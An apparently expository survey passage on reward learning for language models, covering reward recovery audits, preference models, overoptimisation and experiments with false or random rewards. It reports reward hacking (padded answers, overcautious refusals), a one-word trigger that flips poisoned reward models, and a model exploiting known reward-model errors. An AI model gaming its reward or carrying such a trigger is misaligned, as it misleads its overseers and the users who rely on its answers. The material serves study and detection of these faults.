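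To check the results, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model with five reward models whose scores they knew. They then used each recovered reward to train the base model again and had GPT-4 compare the resulting model with the original trained model. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4 rated neither model better overall.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation with the recovered reward | Agreement on which of two answers is better | Win rate of the retrained model |
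|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The recovered rewards were therefore close to the real ones on the kinds of prompts the researchers used. The retraining results are weaker evidence of this, because reproducing the behaviour doesn't require an explicit account of the reward. In a further comparison, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model without building a separate reward network, reached 49.6%, slightly better than the 48.1% for the recovered reward.

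The explicit account helps find reward hacking. The researchers split the scoring network's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activity pattern using a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score. They then looked for features whose contributions were unusually large on known examples of hacking.

In a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 features stood out, covering verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In an overcautious model, 19 stood out, covering stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Given one hacked and one ordinary answer, the combined contribution of these features ranked the hacked one higher 88% of the time for the long-answer model and 86% for the overcautious one. The reward model's own score ranked the hacked answer higher 68% and 71%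 of the time, respectively.

Penalising the suspicious features reduced the overcautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The model also refused slightly more harmful requests, up from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features influenced the behaviour, since changing their reward shifted the behaviour in the expected direction. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is much better at explaining a known problem than at finding new ones.

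### Learning from the hardest comparisons

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity. They trained small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the known reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of completions, with one in each pair from before training and one from after. Standard inverse methods look for a reward that scores the later completion higher, and they weight every pair equally.

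Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning gives extra weight to pairs of completions that the recovered reward misranks or scores almost equally. A second part of the reward network learns only from these pairs and has to separate the completions in each pair by a wider margin. One version of the method finds failures from the margins alone, while another also uses toxicity labels.

Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirements leave fewer possible rewards. This reduces ambiguity but may exclude the true reward. If two completions are equally toxic, the true reward scores them equally, so a rule that requires a wide margin between them will exclude it. The researchers acknowledge that their method may treat a real tie as an error.

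Their results for the largest model suggest that this matters. The table compares standard maximum-entropy learning with the two failure-aware versions. F1 measures how well a reward separates toxic from non-toxic text. The distance from the true reward ignores differences in scale and shift, and a lower distance is better.

| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
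| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, margins only | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that used only margins was the best classifier but the furthest from the true reward according to the paper's table, although the paper's text gives its distance as the smallest. The version with labels got closer to the true reward, but an auditor who already has reliable labels for the behaviour has less need for an inverse method.

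The recovered rewards were still useful for training. Retraining a 360-million-parameter model with the failure-aware reward lowered its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the true one. When few pairs in the data contained a toxic completion followed by a non-toxic one, all the methods did badly, and the failure-aware version sometimes did worse than the standard ones.

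### What the ambiguity means for audits

The ambiguity is mild for single answers, where Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This matches Cao and colleagues' formula with a discount factor of zero, where v(s) is the only free number. An auditor can therefore learn that training favoured a refusal over a helpful answer to the same prompt, but can't compare the scores of answers to different prompts.

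The problem from the chain also occurs in longer tasks. Suppose training has made a model more likely to ask a clarifying question before it answers. Training may have rewarded the question itself, or only the better answer that followed. A method that scores each message separately will give the question a high score either way, just as the shaped rewards gave 4.5 to the step from A to B. If questions stopped leading to better answers, a model trained to value the answers might learn to stop asking, while one trained to value the questions would continue.

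An audit also depends on its assumption about how training produced the model's behaviour. Auditors have an advantage over people who study human preferences, because they often know the training algorithm. But real training stops before reaching the formula's ideal result, so some of the recovered reward may reflect what was easy to learn rather than what scored well.

A recovered reward also does not show that the model is pursuing it. The formula gives a reward for any two models that can produce the same answers, even if developers trained one of them only to imitate a set of poems. That "reward" would describe how the model's writing had changed, even though its training used no reward. To show that a model chooses answers because of the reward it expects, researchers need to intervene, as Højmark and colleagues did when they changed what a model believed about its grader.

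The identifiability results suggest that audits would be stronger if auditors compared the base and trained models in single exchanges, long conversations and tasks with tools, and looked for one reward that explains how their behaviour differs in all three settings. A reward that fits only the single exchanges would poorly predict what the model will do as an agent.

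## Reward models trained on human judgements

The reward models that auditors try to recover are themselves inferred from human judgements. Developers usually have no formula for a good answer, so people judge a sample of answers and a network learns to predict their judgements. The network's predictions then become the scalar reward for training another system, which may need millions of scores, far more than people could give.

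The reward model may learn what people value, or only what tends to accompany it. The system trained on its scores has no direct access to people's judgements, so it learns whichever of the two the reward model learned.

### A person with two keys

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an early system of this kind, called TAMER. A human trainer watched an agent play and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent fitted a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicted the trainer's response to action a in state s, and chose the action with the highest predicted response. It ignored moments without a key press, because the trainer might have looked away.

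TAMER learns to predict a trainer's approval of each action, without summing future approval the way Q-learning sums future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so each key press labels the action as good or bad. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which of many past actions led to a late reward.

Timing was still a problem in MountainCar, where the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. The researchers assumed that a key press referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. An action entirely within the window therefore received 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

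Nine people used feedback to train agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The closest comparable method cleared 5 lines by the third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games.

Researchers still follow TAMER's central idea of training a separate model of the judge to use when the judge is absent, but they have mostly replaced direct approval with comparisons. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same action earns less approval later. Comparing two actions avoids much of this drift.

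### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward formula. They watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot had learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

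Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system selected pairs of clips for a person to compare, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

Each recorded comparison could favour the first clip, favour the second or be a tie, so all 900 together could carry at most about 1,400 bits of information. The reward model generalised from them to score every moment of the robot's behaviour, which let the policy practise for much longer than people would be willing to watch.

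The researchers also tried the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons usually worked almost as well as the real reward. The results were more mixed on Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars before it could pass them.

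Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal even if it never sees a reward. Christiano and colleagues also removed this information by changing the tasks so that episodes no longer ended early.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes the method developers still use, which is to collect preferences, fit a reward model, then train a policy on its scores. For language models, people now compare whole answers instead of clips. The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, with a small final layer that outputs one number. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model. Oprea and Bâra point out that developers then lose a scorer they can audit on its own and reuse to rank or filter answers.

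### From comparisons to scores

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as likely as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

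| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance that a person prefers A | Loss if the person chose A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% preference for the higher-scored answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Beigi and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they recovered rewards from language models.

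The last two rows of the table show that the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can keep pushing two answers' scores apart long after it has ranked them correctly. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted preference then never exceeds 95%, and widening an already large gap barely lowers the loss.

People compared clips instead of scoring them because they found it easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how good each one was. In the robotics tasks, a reward model trained to predict these comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict each clip's true total reward. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

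### Feedback as communication

A person who praises an action may intend the praise as a reward or as a message that the action was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, devised a task in which these two intentions would lead to different feedback. A cartoon dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and should follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner. The other four squares are garden. People responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

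Suppose the dog is one step from the house. Going in earns 1 and ends the episode, stepping back earns 0, and stepping forward again earns 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, pacing back and forth forever is worth

0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.37

A dog that maximises its total reward will therefore never enter the house, but one that treats the praise as evidence of what its owner wants will conclude that forward is the right direction and go in.

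In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback containing at least one profitable loop, even by their own estimates of what the dog would find worthwhile. On average, a dog that went up the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start would have gained 1.20. Potential shaping, described earlier, prevents this because stepping back loses whatever stepping forward gained. Few people seem to give feedback this way spontaneously. Many praised every move onto the path, including moves in the wrong direction.

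Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train dogs that learned from the feedback. Two kinds of dog used Bayes' rule to infer the intended behaviour, and four kinds maximised reward. All six kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that used Bayes' rule consistently went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs were able to learn the task, because a simulated teacher could train all six kinds by giving a large reward only for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden.

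People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if the message is clear.

TAMER would handle the dog's last step, since it takes the action with the highest immediate approval and ignores the praise it could collect by pacing. Most systems trained on reward models maximise total reward instead. A language model that writes one answer and gets one score can't collect more reward by repeating steps, but the problem could return in long tasks where a grader praises each step.

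### What reward models pick up

A person who prefers one answer to another may be weighing correctness, safety, clarity and tone, but the reward model receives only the choice. Anything that regularly accompanies the preferred answers can explain those choices, just as reaching the right-hand wall in CoinRun explained the reward as well as reaching the coin did.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such features by training the same reward model on 25 random subsets of its data. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five. If the model gave the person's choice a probability of 90% when it had trained on that comparison and 40% when it had not, the memorisation score would be 50 points. The researchers did this for two collections of conversations, with about 195,000 comparisons in total.

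The reward model memorised comparisons in which the person had strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues had expected a good reward model to learn general rules for easy cases and memorise the difficult exceptions. They suggest that when the preference is strong, the model can safely reduce its training loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores, as in the last rows of the table above, though this does little for performance on new pairs.

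The reward model also learned facts about how the data had been collected. In one collection, 21 language models had written the answers, and the reward model relied heavily on the style of whichever model people tended to like. In the other, it memorised the preferences of people from a particular recruitment drive. On new comparisons, it instead gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that did what the user asked. It had to memorise the cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

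These are associations between features and the model's performance, so they don't prove that the network computes length or style internally. The main experiments used a small model of about one billion parameters, but a larger one from the same family led to the same conclusions.

Small changes to an answer or its prompt can test more directly what a reward model depends on. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reversed reward models' preferences with three kinds of change. In the first, a language model repeatedly reworded the parts of each answer that most affected its score until the ranking flipped. The second added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. The third was a single word in the prompt, which reversed the ranking in reward models trained on poisoned data.

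The rewording is the best evidence of a fault in ordinary reward models, because the content stayed the same. Since the procedure searched for failures, it shows that they exist but not how often users would encounter them. The added warnings are harder to interpret, because a person might also think less of a correct answer if it ended with a warning that it was misleading.

The same researchers split the reward model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, as Beigi and colleagues did. The altered answers activated an unusual set of these features. Suppressing that set corrected many of the reversed preferences without retraining, but the researchers needed examples of altered answers to find the set.

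Relying on simple features sometimes helps reward models predict people's choices. Oprea and Bâra gave reward models four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The models' scores for telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's choices do depend on these features in combination. But predicting existing choices better doesn't make a reward model safer to train against, and a score that uses length explicitly could be easier to raise by padding answers.

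### Methods that claim to isolate the intended factors

Several methods try to separate the features people care about from those that merely accompany them. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that this is possible under certain conditions. They assume that hidden factors, some intended and some spurious, underlie each answer.

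In the first case, the developer can measure a stand-in for the unwanted feature, such as length. The method looks for everything in the answers that is statistically independent of the stand-in. If no information is lost between the factors and the text, and changes in the stand-in affect every aspect of the spurious factors, the method can provably recover the remaining factors up to a reversible recoding, which is enough to train a reward model on them.

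The drawback is that the method counts any feature that is not independent of length as spurious. If thorough answers tend to be longer, it will discard thoroughness.

In the second case, the developer doesn't know what the unwanted features are but has judgements from several people. Each person's score must be a weighted sum of some of the factors, and the factors and weights must vary enough. Two further conditions concern the people:

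- Every person uses all the intended factors.
- No spurious factor influences everyone.

Suppose one rater is swayed by length, another by flattery, and both care about accuracy. The method can identify accuracy as the intended factor because it is the only one they share. If both raters are swayed by length, Ng and colleagues accept that nothing in the judgements could show that accuracy is intended and length is not. The method therefore needs raters who don't share a bias, which is a demanding condition because a fondness for long or confident answers may well be close to universal. Their experiments concentrate on raters whose biases differ.

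*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method without such a guarantee. It splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the score from the first part only. A second scorer predicts people's choices from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that makes those predictions accurate.

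This alone doesn't determine which part will represent length. If length predicts people's choices, the second scorer could use it, so training creates an incentive to move length from the discarded part into the part that determines the score. A further penalty on the amount of information in the first part works against this, but it doesn't distinguish features that help predict choices from those the score is meant to reflect. Yang and colleagues report lower sensitivity to length and flattery, and better results when they trained language models on the scores. The support for their method is therefore experimental and covers the biases they tested.

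### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model's errors matter more once another system maximises its scores. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, so the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this because people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

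In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect, known as overoptimisation, in language models. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. Smaller proxy reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised answers for the proxies' scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. When the language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best, the gain in gold score followed

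gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's (the KL divergence). The constant α describes the early benefit, and β describes how quickly errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5 it is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with β ln d in place of βd fitted better.

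Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. However, the gold model was also a neural network, so the curves show how far two reward models diverge rather than how people would have judged the answers.

The proxy's score for an answer can be thought of as its true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring answers selects for both high quality and errors that raise the score. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of any increase in score is a real gain in quality, however strict the selection. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the very highest scores come almost entirely from errors. Thomas Kwa and two co-authors showed in 2024 that, in this case, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model may not help.

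Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that direct preference optimisation and similar methods also make answers worse if optimisation goes too far, although they have no separate reward model. According to Oprea and Bâra's review, averaging several reward models makes the scores more robust but leaves blind spots that a policy can exploit. They also note that high accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results in training. During training, a policy moves towards kinds of answers that people haven't judged, which the held-out comparisons don't cover.

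Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Overoptimisation begins when further training on the score makes the answers worse. Reward hacking can happen without overoptimisation, as when a model pads its answers to raise its score but the answers are still improving overall. Verhoeven and colleagues, however, treat the two terms as synonyms. Researchers have also studied a language model that had information about its reward model's errors and exploited them.

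In 2022, Joar Skalse and three co-authors formally defined a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected total while lowering that of the true reward. They proved that almost every proxy is hackable if the system may use any policy, including random ones. The exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is constant. An imperfect reward model can therefore be useful only over a limited range of policies, so developers restrict how far training may go.

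### Whether one number is enough

All of this work reduces human judgement to a single number. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and two colleagues propose that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. They consider a scalar sufficient because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

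Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent agents need several rewards at once. Suppose answer A gets 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, answer B gets 0 and 10, and answer C gets 4 for both. No weighted average ranks C first, because either A or B scores at least 5. But someone who wants an answer that is acceptable on both would choose C.

The scalar reward need not be an average. Scoring each answer by its lower mark puts C first, but this approach works only if the designer knows the right rule in advance. A final score of 4 could come from marks of 4 and 4 or of 4 and 9, so a system that kept only that score can't adjust if people later decide that safety matters more. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that relying on one number creates an unacceptable risk of unsafe behaviour, even where it produces intelligent behaviour.

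Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the conditions under which a scalar reward can express a goal, meaning that pursuing the goal is the same as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Four are the classical conditions for expected utility, including that any two outcomes can be compared and that preferences are never circular. A fifth requires that adding the same step before two futures scales the difference in their value by a fixed factor.

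*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that these conditions exclude goals with outcomes that can't be compared or values that can't be traded against each other. People seem to meet such cases. Christiano and colleagues let human raters mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the training data, but the reward model still gave both clips a score.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest step. For example, a robot must pass through two walls, each with a left and a right door, and should use the same side both times. Its position between the walls is the same whichever door it used. The two mixed routes consist of the same four moves as "left, left" and "right, right", so the two pairs of routes must earn the same combined total. If "left, left" and "right,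 right" both earn the highest possible total, both mixed routes must earn it too, and the reward can't discourage them. A reward machine with a state for the first door solves the problem while still giving one number at a time, so the difficulty here is missing memory rather than the use of a scalar. The paper also gives efficient methods for deciding whether a task can be expressed and for finding a suitable reward if it can.

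Disagreement between people causes a different problem. If 60% of choices favour answer A over answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula scores A about 0.41 higher than B. The gap is the same whether every rater slightly prefers A or 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with two thirds of people preferring A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The formula fits this cycle best by giving all three answers the same score, which wrongly predicts a 50% preference for each pair.

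One response is to learn several scores and combine them differently for different people. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with five scorers, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. The model learned only from choices between pairs of answers. In the conventional version, the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts behaved alike. When the researchers added penalties for spreading the weight and for agreement between experts, the experts specialised in academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. The researchers used the dataset's topic labels only after training, to check what the experts had learned.

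| Reward model | Accuracy on people's choices | Top prompts that match the expert's topic |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 70.7% | – |
| Conventional experts | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| Specialised experts | 70.2% | 84.8% |

Specialisation lowered accuracy by two or three points on average but made the model much easier to adapt. In a separate test with 50 examples of a new preference, changing only the router's weights improved accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the conventional experts.

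Models can therefore learn more structure from simple choices than a single global score captures. But the structure the researchers could check mostly concerned subject matter, which the router can detect from the prompt. They didn't show that the experts had separated criteria such as honesty and kindness, which can conflict within one answer. The adapted model still combines its experts' outputs into one number for each person, so it handles disagreement between people better than conflict between the things one person values.

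## Language models given true, false and random rewards

A language model's answers may improve during training on rewards because it learned something from the rewards, or for another reason, such as practice with the format of the task. Researchers can tell which by repeating the experiment with false rewards. If the model improves just as much, the information in the rewards can't explain the improvement.

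### Scores in the prompt

The simplest version of the test involves no training. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, showed a model its own earlier attempts at a task, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. After each new attempt, the researchers added it and its reward to the prompt. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could learn only from the prompt, much as the LSTM agents in the lever games adapted within an episode through their memory. The prompt also included an instruction, which alternated between asking for an answer unlike the earlier ones and asking for the best answer the model could build from the highest-scoring ones.

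One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems without being told whether any attempt was correct. Instead, after each step, the same model with a different prompt rated how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The rating should be 3, the maximum, if 4 and 6 remain, and 0 if 5 and 5 remain.

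| Method | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| Repeated attempts with written self-criticism (two methods) | 44% and 47% |
| Repeated independent attempts | 49% |
| Repeated attempts with all earlier attempts and scores in the prompt | 90% |

Seeing earlier attempts could help even without scores, because the model can avoid repeating itself. Song and colleagues therefore ran one version with every reward set to 0 and another with no rewards, where they just asked the model for a different answer each time. Both did worse than the versions with real rewards.

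They also asked the model for the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended, which it couldn't already know. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the attempt. With these scores, the attempts kept improving for 200 rounds, while the comparison methods soon levelled off. This is their best evidence that a model can extract information from scores, although a longer attempt can also score higher by covering more words.

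### False scores in the prompt

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared true scores with random scores, flipped scores and no scores. In their programming tasks, the true score was the share of tests that a program passed, so a program that passed 80% of its tests had a flipped score of 20%.

In the first experiment, a nine-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3.5-9B, built up a history of attempts under each condition. All four conditions beat answering without a history by similar margins. On the programming tasks, the model did slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones. A system that learned mainly from its rewards should have done much worse with flipped scores, because flipping gives the worst programs the highest scores.

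The histories in that experiment could differ between conditions, so Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every condition used the same five attempts. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of two programming benchmarks, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

| Effect of showing earlier attempts with true scores | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 213 |
| Improvement, but random or flipped scores worked at least as well | 133 |
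| Improvement, and true scores worked best | 14 |

The 14 pairs that depended on the reward are 4% of the total and about 10% of the 147 pairs that improved. The classification treats ties as not depending on the reward. If a model passes every test with both true and random scores, the pair goes in the middle row, so the table may understate the reward's influence on easy problems.

Kwon and colleagues also measured, in Qwen-3.5-9B only, how strongly an attempt's score affects the model's tendency to copy it. Including the worst attempt in the prompt made each of its tokens (words or parts of words) about 52% more likely on average. The increase was 43% with the attempt's true, low score attached and 61% with a false, high score. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the score's largest effect was about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

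The rates at which the model reproduced whole programs are less clear-cut.

| What the model saw | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change is in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. For the best attempt, adding a true score raised the copying rate by 1.2 percentage points, more than the 0.7 points from showing the attempt itself, so the 14% figure doesn't describe every case. But moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a far larger effect than adding its score, raising the rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

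The model's average score stayed at about 0.24 when the researchers shuffled lines of code in the middle of the earlier attempts, but fell to 0.12 when the attempts came from a different problem. The model seems to have taken relevant pieces from earlier attempts, regardless of the order of the pieces or the attempts' scores.

### Why the two results differ

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about rewards on ScienceWorld, a text-based set of simulated science experiments, so the choice of task can't fully explain their disagreement. They also used different models and prompts. Song and colleagues mostly used larger models, filled the prompt with as many attempts as would fit, and told the model when to explore. Performance fell when they kept only the last three attempts. Kwon and colleagues showed the model at most ten attempts, and their open models had no more than nine billion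 parameters.

Kwon and colleagues' changes to the scores provide the cleaner test. When every reward in the history is 0, the prompt shows only failures, which could affect the model's next answer for reasons unrelated to learning which attempts were better. Song and colleagues' version without rewards also used a different instruction. Random scores avoid both problems because they remove only the connection between attempt and score and leave the prompt looking the same.

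However, the scores had little chance to affect the results in Kwon and colleagues' programming tasks. A model often either knows how to write a short program or can't write it at all, and in most pairs the history didn't help. In the abstract-writing task, the model could get the missing facts only from the scores. Testing a large model on that task with a long history and flipped or random scores would show whether the two findings conflict. According to Kwon and colleagues, models with more than 100 billion parameters remain untested, as do models trained specifically to learn from rewards in the prompt and tasks where the reward conflicts with what the model already prefers.

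### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

Developers get much larger improvements when rewards change the weights. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

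change in weights ∝ (reward − group average) × (direction that makes this answer more likely)

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Many versions also divide each push by the spread of the group's rewards.

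In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early demonstration that rewards can improve a language model's reasoning. DeepSeek started from a model that had only learned to predict text and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write much longer solutions and to go back over its own steps, although neither was directly rewarded.

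Such training can succeed while changing very few of the network's weights. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a simple update rule that changed fewer than 0.02% of its weights. This rule performed as well as the standard one, which changed about 9%. The result fits the earlier one with 13 trainable numbers, but 0.02% of eight billion is still over a million weights, so the small percentage alone doesn't show that training added nothing new.

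### Training on random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on several kinds of false reward. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only wrong answers, accuracy rose by 24.1 points.

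Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. They push each answer up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that the training algorithm treats the two directions unequally. It uses each batch of answers for several updates and stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach that limit, which would be 108%, but a token with a probability of 5% reaches it at 6%. Upward pushes on rare tokens therefore get cut off more often, and the model's existing habits grow stronger. This model already tended to write out its reasoning as computer code, and answers with code were more often correct. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%.

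This explains why the effect depends on the model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, perhaps because their existing behaviors were less useful.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of the text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Training may therefore strengthen a habit of recalling memorised answers. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internal activity of a model trained on false rewards and found that its accuracy on the newer LiveMathBench improved only marginally. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it may simply have learned to present its answers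 in the expected format.

Some of the apparent gain may also come from artificially low scores before training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, substantially lowered the Qwen models' initial scores. Training could then raise the scores just by teaching the models to cope with the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that these models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which makes experiments with different prompts hard to compare.

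These explanations can all be partly right. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a challenge to the first two, based on claims that the bias from the limit is too small to explain the gains and that random rewards help some models outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open.

The experiments show that researchers need to compare against a random-reward run before crediting the rewards for an improvement on an old benchmark. They don't show that the truth of a reward is unimportant in general, because only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model had not seen.

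*Probe with Participation Trophies* uses random rewards to measure ability that a model already has but doesn't show. If a model improves under random rewards, the ability must already have been within its reach, so the size of the improvement indicates how much was dormant. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether they came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompt can therefore bring out useful behaviour even when neither the question nor the reward contains any information about mathematics.

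### New abilities or more frequent ones

Random rewards are an extreme case of a wider dispute over whether training on correct rewards gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more often. Researchers usually test this by giving the model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

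Suppose a model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 60% of the time and never solves B, so its average success rate on one attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained on verifiable rewards did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the training mostly makes correct solutions more frequent and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Also in 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes went back over its own reasoning before any reward training.

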